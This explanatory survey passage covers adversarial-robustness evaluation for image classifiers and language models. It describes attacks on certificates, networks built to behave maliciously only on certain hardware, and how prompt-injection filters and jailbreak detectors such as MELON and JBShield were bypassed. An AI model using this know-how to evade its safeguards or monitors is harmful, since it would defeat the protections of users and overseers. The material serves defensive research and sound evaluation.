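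The Shadow Attack doesn't limit the norm of the change. To keep the result natural-looking, it penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large average changes to each colour, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The result tends to look like a smooth change in lighting. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack averages its loss over 400 noisy copies, so that most of them get the same wrong label.

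It found an adversarial example for every picture on which the smoothed classifier hadn't abstained. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered pictures had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for ordinary ones. A rule that trusted only large radii would therefore have favoured the attacker's pictures. On ImageNet with σ = 1, however, the mean was 0.64 for altered pictures and 1.04 for ordinary ones, so the paper's own figures don't support its claim that spoofed radii are larger on average throughout.

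Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks that use interval-style bounds, again on CIFAR-10. For the smaller networks at an L∞ limit of 8/255, an average of 33% of the altered pictures received a certificate for a wrong label, while only 28% of ordinary pictures received one for the right label. The result at 2/255 is unclear, because the attack's success rate is roughly 15% in the text, but the table implies about 46% for the same networks.

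This doesn't refute the certificates, which never covered such large changes. The paper warns that a certificate isn't evidence that the label is correct, but it doesn't offer a fix. A tester who needs protection against changes in lighting has to include them in the threat model.

### Rounding errors

Other failures do contradict the certificates, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside certified radii. Their attack finds the direction of the nearest class boundary, moves almost the full radius that way, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values.

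On MNIST, the attack fooled linear classifiers up to 23% of the time when ordinary floating-point code measured the size of the change. The highest rate fell to 0.16% when the researchers required a guaranteed upper bound on that size to be within the radius. The neural-network verifier β-CROWN wrongly approved 53 of 2,078 adversarial pictures for a very small network, and an exact solver wrongly approved 1,531 of 9,671 for a larger one.

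Many of these violations are tiny, for example in the thirteenth decimal place, and would hardly matter for a real image. But the error grows with the number of operations and depends on the model, so subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't a general solution. Jin and colleagues propose using interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range that certainly contains the true value, and reporting the lower end of the range for the radius. This reduced the attack's success on randomly generated linear classifiers to zero.

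Randomised smoothing can fail by a much larger amount. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a base classifier for a single pixel that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it always does, but with rounding it almost always does for noisy copies of 210/255 and often doesn't for those of other values. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the smoothed classifier gave a different answer at 0, about 0.82 away.

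Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, sorted into two groups of classes. Their classifier had 100% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 3, yet every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Nobody would train such a classifier by accident, but a company could build one to pass an official test on known pictures. Voráček and Hein also give a version of smoothing that stays valid under rounding and needs almost no extra computation for ordinary images. On the normal classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to those from the original version.

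Even a careful verifier's proof may not apply to the network as deployed, because floating-point rounding can change the network's output. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Reordering the same additions can also change the result, and the order may vary between runs on parallel hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used these differences to build networks that behave normally in theory but maliciously on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this.

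Interval arithmetic doesn't fully solve this problem, because it bounds the exact result, and the deployed system may compute something different. Szász and colleagues argue that verification has to account for the deployment environment, and mention one alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound. Sun and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. This removes doubt about the theorem but not about the code or the hardware. A simple way to test the code and hardware is to attack the deployed model inside its certified radii. If the certificate is deterministic, a single successful attack there shows that something is wrong.

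### What theory says about the limits

Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest possible for their method. For any change longer than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), some base classifier has the same vote on the original picture but leads to a different answer on the altered one. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier except a lower bound on the winning class's probability and an upper bound on every other class's. A real network may be robust to much larger changes, and a proof that used its structure might show this.

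A change that moves all n pixel values by ε has an L2 length of ε√n, so the vote alone can't certify an L∞ limit above the L2 radius divided by √n. An L2 radius of 1.16 gives an L∞ limit of about 5/255 on CIFAR-10 but less than 1/255 on a 224 by 224 picture. Larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise, so the tester can raise σ to partly make up for this. Other noise distributions may suit L∞ better than Gaussian noise.

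Some limits come from the data itself and apply to every classifier, however it is tested or certified. Tramèr and Boneh proved one such limit for artificial data, on which no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 changes. Another limit applies to any data: two pictures with different correct labels, such as the 3 and the 8, can't both have correct certificates larger than half the distance between them. Neither result rules out a classifier that resists every small change on real photographs, or shows how to build one.

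## The same evaluation problem in defences for language models

Language models have much the same weakness as image classifiers, in that a carefully chosen input can produce an output the developer tried to prevent. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer wanted it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes.

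### What changes when the input is text

An image attack has to stay within a distance limit such as 8/255, but text has no agreed equivalent. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any original prompt, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Testers therefore usually measure the attempts, hours or money an attack takes instead of distance. These figures are upper bounds too, because a better attacker might need less.

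The search is also harder because a token (the word or piece of a word that a model reads as one unit) can only be swapped for another, whereas a pixel can change slightly. Gradient attacks on text compute a gradient as if tokens could vary smoothly, then switch to real tokens, which may lose the improvement the gradient predicted. GCG, the best-known attack of this kind, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, so the failure of one is weak evidence that a defence works.

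Success is also harder to define, because a wrong label is easy to count but a jailbroken model may give a vague or incorrect answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two jailbreaks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Testers often have a language model mark each answer against a list of points that a full answer would contain, but an attack can exploit the marking. One of Nasr and colleagues' attack programs learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which was no evidence about the defence, so the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand. Prompt injections are easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or made the payment.

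### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, published their study in October 2025. They attacked twelve defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add instructions or markers that remind the model what its task is.
- Training defences teach the model to resist examples of known attacks.
- Filters use a separate model to detect and block suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden test that an injection should disturb.

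The attackers fell into four classes: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and people. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that trained on its own successes and failures. The search attacker used a language model to rewrite the most promising attempts so far. The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work and did not restrict computing power to the small amounts common in earlier tests.

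The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the twelve defences. The table compares the results of the new automated attacks with earlier results, taken either from those papers or from a benchmark's fixed attacks. The filter results are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Kind | Earlier or fixed attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: as low as 1% | Both over 95%; RPO 98% |
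| Training | MetaSecAlign: 2% | MetaSecAlign 96%; Circuit Breakers 100%; StruQ 100% |
| Filters | PIGuard 0%; Protect AI 15%; PromptGuard 26%; Model Armor 28% | PIGuard 71%; Protect AI 90%; PromptGuard 94%; Model Armor 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel: almost no attacks missed; MELON 23% | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; MELON 95% |

Attacks on MELON show how much knowledge of the defence helped. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. A search that used no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time. When given the design, the search found injections that worked only in the first run, and success rose to 95%.

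The results also depend on the underlying model. Fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so they could not be used to test whether a defence helped. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time, and adding Spotlighting reduced this to 47%. This drop suggests that Spotlighting may have helped on this model, contrary to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. However, the search's results vary a lot, so a single run is not enough to confirm this.

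They argue that testing had become worse than it was in image research a decade earlier, because designers reused old prompts or ran general-purpose attacks without adapting them. The comparison seems fair for defences tested only in those ways. The designers of most of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had at least tried an adaptive attack on their own defence.

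Some designers of language-model defences do try to adapt their attacks, and they can make the same mistakes. JBShield looks inside the model for two signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. If the scores are t and j and the thresholds are τₜ and τⱼ, an attacker escapes detection when

min( t − τₜ, j − τⱼ ) ≤ 0,

so lowering one score is enough. JBShield's designers had modified GCG to lower the harmful-content score and raise the jailbreaking score, and they reported no successes in some settings. Raising the second score does nothing to help an attack escape detection. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, concentrated on lowering the harmful-content score while suppressing the model's tendency to refuse, and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. They then proposed a replacement that compares signals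 across several layers. Their own adaptive attack on it succeeded at most 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. That is a better test than most new defences get, but it still needs repeating by someone who didn't design the defence.

### People against programs

Automated attacks on images soon outperformed manual ones, but people have often done better than automated attacks on text. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack defences over several turns of conversation. They succeeded more than 70% of the time, while the reported success rates of automated attacks on the same defences were in single digits. But the automated attacks had only one turn, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from human skill and how much from the longer conversation.

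Nasr and colleagues compared their search attack with human attackers on the same 29 scenarios. Each scenario had at least one person who succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares one run of a program with the best result from up to several hundred people. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The program might also have done better with restarts, and newer language models may attack better than the 2025 model it used.

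Success per attempt is a poor measure of a defence when people choose what to attack. In the same contest, people succeeded in 9.3% of submissions against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and in 23.8% when the PromptGuard filter protected it. The rate was probably higher because different people attacked the two versions or because they had learned from earlier attempts, not because the filter made the agent easier to fool.

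Low success rates per attempt can also hide a serious weakness. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. However, they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often would not have.

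### AutoDojo and limits on what an agent can do

Contests are expensive and hard to repeat, so Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated adaptive testing for prompt injection. In their benchmark, a language model studies which earlier injections worked, guesses what kind of defence is present, and writes a new one. It gets only six rounds per target and learns only how often each injection succeeded. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept a fixed attack's success rate low. The adaptive attack did clearly better against four of them, the exception being Progent. These are some of the changes on that model:

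| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The attack's success rate against DRIFT more than doubled but stayed low, so "broken" would describe PIGuard much better than DRIFT. None of these figures is a worst case. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, where the search could make 800 queries, PIGuard let through 71% of injections, although the agent ran on a different model.

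A filter has to recognise an injection from its wording, which an attacker can change until it looks like ordinary information. Defences built into the system instead restrict what the agent can do. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews and the system infers that the agent only needs to read, it can block every payment. An injected review then can't cause a payment, however it is worded. Progent restricts tools in roughly this way. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from, so that text from an untrusted source can't decide a sensitive action. Like a certificate for an image classifier, this protection covers attacks nobody has thought of, but only if the policy is right.

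Defending agents is difficult because many useful tasks require them to act on what they read. A user might ask an agent to pay the bill in a file, or to do everything on an online to-do list. PIGuard let through 17.3% of adaptive injections when the user had specified the whole task and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the content. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE let through at most 11% in every category, partly because they often allowed only reading on the open-ended tasks, which also blocks some legitimate work. With DRIFT, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2% without it. CaMeL protected best overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points, though ROPE's result needs an outside check because Ma and several of the same colleagues designed it.

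None of the twelve defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* plans all its actions before reading untrusted content. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that do, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the kinds of defence they tested, but they don't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

### What defenders can do that image classifiers can't

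Most image tests assume the attacker has a copy of the model and can run it as many times as they like. A company that hosts a language model sees every query and can limit the number of queries, ban accounts and add checks around the model. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time, but 10 attempts only 5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the number of attempts still affects the chance of success. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

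The system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic has held up well under long expert testing. A detector that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. Both assess an answer together with the question, because a coded answer can look harmless on its own. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to find one jailbreak that would work on eight dangerous questions. An answer counted as a success if it covered at least half as many points on the marking list as an unprotected model's answer. One jailbreak worked on more than five of the questions, and none worked on all eight. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

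This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it doesn't show that the system is better than the previous version, which had five serious failures in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, so finding one is unremarkable. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on every question during the earlier version's paid testing programme either, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

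*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that defeated Constitutional Classifiers, the family this system belongs to. Many of the attack's queries were flagged during its search, so the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one alone. A test that switches off bans and monitoring measures only the classifier, and may greatly understate how hard it is to attack the whole service.

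Another measure of progress is how long experts need to jailbreak a model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that for some models this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for his team at the institute. The team still jailbroke every system it tested.

### Which lessons carry over from images

Fixed tests are still useful for finding weak defences. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques against each of four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found a jailbreak that worked across a whole area of risk for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI rightly calls its standard a floor, since a jailbreak of this general kind has drawn cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AI Frontiers'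 *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

Testers should also keep combining the results of different attacks on each test case. AutoDojo's adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because its rules required an injection different from all the starting examples. When that happens, reporting only the adaptive result would make the defence look stronger than the fixed attack had shown it to be.

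Attacks also transfer between language models, although unevenly. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, but they also found 95 successful attacks on a Qwen model that worked on none of the closed models. An attacker may therefore be able to do much of the search for attacks on a model that nobody monitors, which weakens the case for relying on query limits. The developer of a model with public weights can't enforce such limits at all.

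The checks for masked gradients work less well on text. On images, a gradient attack that does worse than random search suggests a fault in the test. On text, this can happen even when the gradients are correct, because so much of their information is lost when the attack converts its result to real tokens. No program yet does for text what AutoAttack does for ordinary image classifiers, so a convincing test still needs skilled people who know how the defence works.

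## Stating and judging a robustness claim

Readers usually have only the designers' own tests by which to judge a new defence. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They ask designers to report enough detail for an outsider to find any mistakes.

### What to report

The table combines their main recommendations with lessons from later failures.

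| What to report | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Threat model: the attacker's goal, knowledge and limit on changes, with a reason for the limit | A claim that nobody can refute |
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the share of them the defence rejects | A defence that gains robustness by failing at its ordinary task |
| All attack settings: loss, steps, step size and restarts, plus κ and the range of c for Carlini–Wagner | A weak attack that readers can't recognise as weak |
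| Attack success against the number of steps, and the result with twice as many | A search that stopped too early |
| Accuracy at a series of limits, continuing until it reaches zero | Masked gradients, or a ranking that depends on one limit |
| An attack on the whole defence, with a loss that matches how it decides | Robustness only to attackers who ignore the defence |
| Results combined image by image | Accuracy overstated because different attacks break different images |
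| Code, the trained model and the saved adversarial examples | Programming errors by the designer or the attacker |

Doubling the number of steps is an easy way to test whether an attack has converged. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at an L∞ limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some cases have needed a million. An attack can also stop improving because it is stuck, as one did on the ensemble diversity defence.

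Accuracy on unaltered inputs matters because most inputs may not come from an attacker. Suppose a defence lowers ordinary accuracy from 95% to 92% and raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 50%. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm only when attackers supply more than about 5.7% of the inputs. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.6%.

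Designers should release the same model they tested, since a retrained copy may behave differently. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a single command that runs the complete defence on one input. Designers tend to write evaluation code for speed, but an outsider first needs code that is simple and correct.

Comparisons with older defences should use the lowest accuracy anyone has found. If a defence's designers reported 99% and a later attack reduced this to 80%, the correct figure is 80%. Carlini and colleagues also prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a long table of attacks that are nearly the same.

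*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns readers not to use its checklist mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, did not satisfy them all. A missing item is therefore a reason to examine a robustness claim more closely, but it doesn't refute the claim by itself.

### A defence for CLIP

A paper from June 2026 includes both a Carlini–Wagner test and an adaptive attack, so it makes a good worked example. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, propose a defence for CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". The defence, called MAC, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and processes each picture as follows:

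1. Make a second copy of the picture, randomly rotated by up to 5 degrees, shifted by up to 4% and rescaled by up to 8%. Blur, noise or a change of colour may be added at random.
2. Take four gradient steps on each copy to move its embedding, CLIP's internal description of the picture, away from its starting point. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255. The idea is that an attack has put the embedding in the wrong place, so moving it away should help.
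3. Transform each copy at random again and measure how far its embedding moves. If the movement is well above 0.7, apply the change from step 2 in full, and if it is well below, hardly apply it.
4. Average the class scores of the two copies.

The table shows average accuracy over ten datasets. TTC is an earlier defence that also pushes the embedding away from its starting point. Without an attack, CLIP scored 58.9% and MAC 58.7%.

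| Attack | CLIP alone | TTC | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, an ordinary iterative attack, 100 steps | 0.0% | 6.8% | 45.2% |
| DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes the picture | 0.0% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.1% | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| AutoAttack | 0.1% | 8.4% | 47.4% |
| Adaptive attack on MAC | 0.0% | 2.4% | 17.5% |

**PGD and AutoAttack.** Kim and Um made the PGD examples on CLIP without MAC, so the first row shows how MAC does against an oblivious attacker. They describe only the last attack as working through MAC, which suggests that the other three were oblivious too. The AutoAttack result fits this, because AutoAttack left MAC with 2.2 points more accuracy than PGD did, even though it contains a stronger gradient attack and had the same L∞ limit of 4/255. This can happen when examples made for one model are tried on another. Even running AutoAttack directly on MAC would not have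 settled whether MAC is robust, because MAC makes random choices and runs an optimisation while classifying. RobustBench excludes defences that do either.

The Carlini–Wagner attack used a fixed c of 3, κ = 0, 500 steps and a learning rate of 0.01, and it fooled undefended CLIP almost every time. But Kim and Um call the attack L2-bounded without giving a bound or any distances, so the result doesn't measure robustness to changes of a particular size. With κ = 0, a slight shift or blur may undo the adversarial examples. MAC kept about four-fifths of its ordinary accuracy, and simple blurring had undone roughly the same share of such examples on MNIST. TTC also did well, scoring 42.3%, but it scored only 6.8% against PGD, so a good score on this test is weak evidence of resistance even to other standard attacks. Higher values of κ would have made the test more useful.

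DI²-FGSM resizes the picture at random during the search, so its examples depend less on the exact position of each pixel. It cut MAC's accuracy to 21.3%, apparently without using any knowledge of the defence. Another experiment in the paper helps explain this. Without the random rotation, shift and rescaling, MAC's accuracy against PGD fell from 45.2% to 6.0%. Much of its protection seems to come from moving the picture slightly out of line with the attacker's changes, although these transformations also control how strongly MAC counterattacks.

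**The adaptive attack.** Only this row concerns an attacker who knows about MAC, and 17.5% is an upper bound that a better attack could probably lower. At each of 100 steps, the attack runs MAC forwards but computes the gradient as if MAC had left the picture unchanged. This is a poor approximation for the transformed copy, because a 4% shift moves everything in a 224-pixel-wide picture by about 9 pixels, so the gradient applies to the wrong places. The approximation isn't needed for shifts and rotations, which have usable gradients. Sabre's evaluation had a similar flaw.

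The approximation also leaves out how MAC sets the strength of its counterattack. At the paper's settings, MAC applies about 5% of the counterattack when the embedding moves by 0.67 and about 95% when it moves by 0.73. An attacker might switch the counterattack off by adding a penalty for movement above 0.67, much as earlier attacks added a penalty for a detector's score. Averaging the gradient over many random copies might also help, since the attack as described uses only one transformed copy per step. An attacker who can resubmit a picture also gets new random choices each time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to this kind of attacker, and that defences often don't need randomness.

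Kim and Um do not report whether the adaptive attack had converged, how it performed at other limits, or what share of pictures survived every attack. That share could be anywhere from zero to 17.5%, because the adaptive attack and DI²-FGSM may have succeeded on different pictures.

One of their results shows the same warning sign as Sabre's, with higher accuracy under attack than without one. With a larger version of CLIP, MAC scored 28.0% on unaltered pictures of aircraft and 31.3% under PGD. The paper presents this as exceptional robustness.

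The paper also notes that MAC did better than TTC under the adaptive attack. But a third defence, R-TPT, scored 36.2% in the same test, more than twice MAC's score. The attack was designed for MAC, so neither comparison shows which defence would do best if each faced an attack designed for it.

Kim and Um conclude that MAC has "superior resilience to both standard and adaptive adversarial threats", but their results justify at most a narrower conclusion. On ten datasets, at an L∞ limit of 4/255, MAC raised CLIP's accuracy from 0% to 45.2% against PGD examples made without knowledge of the defence, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.2 points. Accuracy with MAC was 21.3% against DI²-FGSM, and is at most 17.5% against an attacker who knows about the defence. This supports the first of the four claims at the start, that the model withstood particular runs to a stated extent. The published code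 should make it fairly easy for others to try a stronger attack.

### Blurring and compression in a 2024 study

The paper on MAC at least reports an attack on the complete defence. Villegas-Ch, Jaramillo-Alcázar and Luján-Mora (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Adversarial Attacks*, call noise reduction, compression and Gaussian blurring effective countermeasures without reporting such an attack. They attacked VGG16, a standard image network, with the one-step fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and cleaned the altered pictures only afterwards. The attacks therefore did not take the cleaning into account, although attacks that do so were well known by then.

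There is little evidence that the defence works even against an oblivious attacker. The study's accuracy figures compare the model before and after each attack, so they don't show how much accuracy cleaning restores. Its main example is a single photograph of a beagle. All three attacks changed the label, but a later table, in the section on countermeasures, lists the PGD and Carlini–Wagner versions as "beagle" again. Cleaning may have restored the label, but the paper attributes the result to weak attacks.

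The attack settings were also poor. The limit was 0.3 for the one-step attack but only 0.1 for PGD. PGD took 40 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, so if each step changed a pixel by 0.001, the total change could not exceed 0.04. These settings may explain why accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.65 under the one-step attack but only to 0.68 under PGD. The Carlini–Wagner results are inconsistent. The abstract reports a 35% decrease in accuracy, the largest of the three, but the results section gives an accuracy of 0.70, which would be the smallest decrease.

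These results support only the claim that cleaning may have restored the label of one photograph. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison of attacks on images and text, more carefully treats simple preprocessing as a partial mitigation, but readers still need to know which attackers it stops.

### Is partial robustness worth having?

Carlini and colleagues find no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence. In his 2018 recommendations, Carlini also wrote that researchers had already solved this case many times, so another solution would not be progress. The group wants testers to assume an attacker who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack, and doubts that many real attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

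Gilmer and colleagues start from the attackers that real systems face. They sort attacks by what the attacker may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody could tell | No compelling example found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Any input that seems normal to people | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
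| Any input that carries a particular content or function | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | A face shown to unlock a stolen phone |

They surveyed well over fifty defence papers, nearly all of which gave the attacker a randomly chosen input and a limit, in some norm, on how far it could be changed. None of the examples fits those rules well. A spammer, for instance, can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

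It also matters whether the defender or the attacker commits first. Researchers usually assume that the defender commits to a model and the attacker then studies it. If the attacker has to commit first, a fixed attack produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can learn to recognise. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the detectors Carlini and Wagner broke might therefore still be useful to a defender who can respond to each new attack. Similarly, an imperfect malware classifier can catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers or send suspicious files to the right experts.

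The stricter side's best reply is that attackers don't have to understand a defence to get past it. MAC's accuracy under DI²-FGSM was less than half its accuracy under PGD, and anyone could have chosen DI²-FGSM from a library of attacks. MagNet likewise resisted oblivious Carlini–Wagner attacks much better than oblivious elastic-net ones. A claim that a defence stops oblivious attackers may therefore hold only for the attacks its designer ran.

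Some attacks do need inconspicuous changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) considers people who ask an AI model about a picture and assume that it perceives what they do. An attack meant to mislead these users could be given away by an obvious change. The researchers used public CLIP models and a method from 2016 to make small changes to pictures, and the results fooled commercial models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to have people misidentified or to get sexual images past filters, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Zhang and colleagues agree, however, that simpler methods like stickers often work just as well in areas such as autonomous driving.

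This example also supports the other side, because adversarial examples made on public CLIP models are the kind that MAC resists best. A similar defence might therefore stop some of these attacks with few drawbacks. But the attacker can test pictures on a private account and post only those that work, which would reduce the benefit.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose attackers can't access the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, but say that some versions of the techniques in them may improve robustness. A claim of partial robustness seems legitimate if the designer names the attackers it covers and gives evidence that real attackers fit that description, which an oblivious test alone does not provide.

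A company running a system also has to deal with the attacks it fails to prevent. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning covers ways to mitigate attacks and manage their consequences, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. Human review, for example, can limit the damage from a wrong answer without making the model harder to fool.

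### When outsiders can't repeat the test

Partial protection is especially hard to judge when a company combines several defences and keeps the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have clearly protected users from harmful content, but they object that the complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous adaptive tests that others can repeat. Companies also update hosted models without announcing it, so someone repeating a test may be attacking a different system.

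The scoring can favour the defence as well. Suppose a defence filters a language model's answers with a classifier, and the tester uses a similar classifier to judge which answers are harmful. Both classifiers will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defence can score almost perfectly while letting them through. A defence that refuses every request also looks safe, and the loss of usefulness is harder to measure for a language model than for an image classifier because people use language models for so many tasks.

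A report on a hosted language model therefore also needs to state the model's version and the date of the test. Its results need to come from a judge that works differently from the defence's own filter and has been checked against human ratings. The tester should also measure performance on ordinary tasks.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that research now looks less tidy because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones. They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case robustness has barely improved. They suggest that papers state whether they aim to expose a practical danger or advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a practical danger can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm exactly. For scientific work, they recommend narrow problems with precise definitions, like those that norm limits provided for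 images, so that researchers can compare defences and measure progress.
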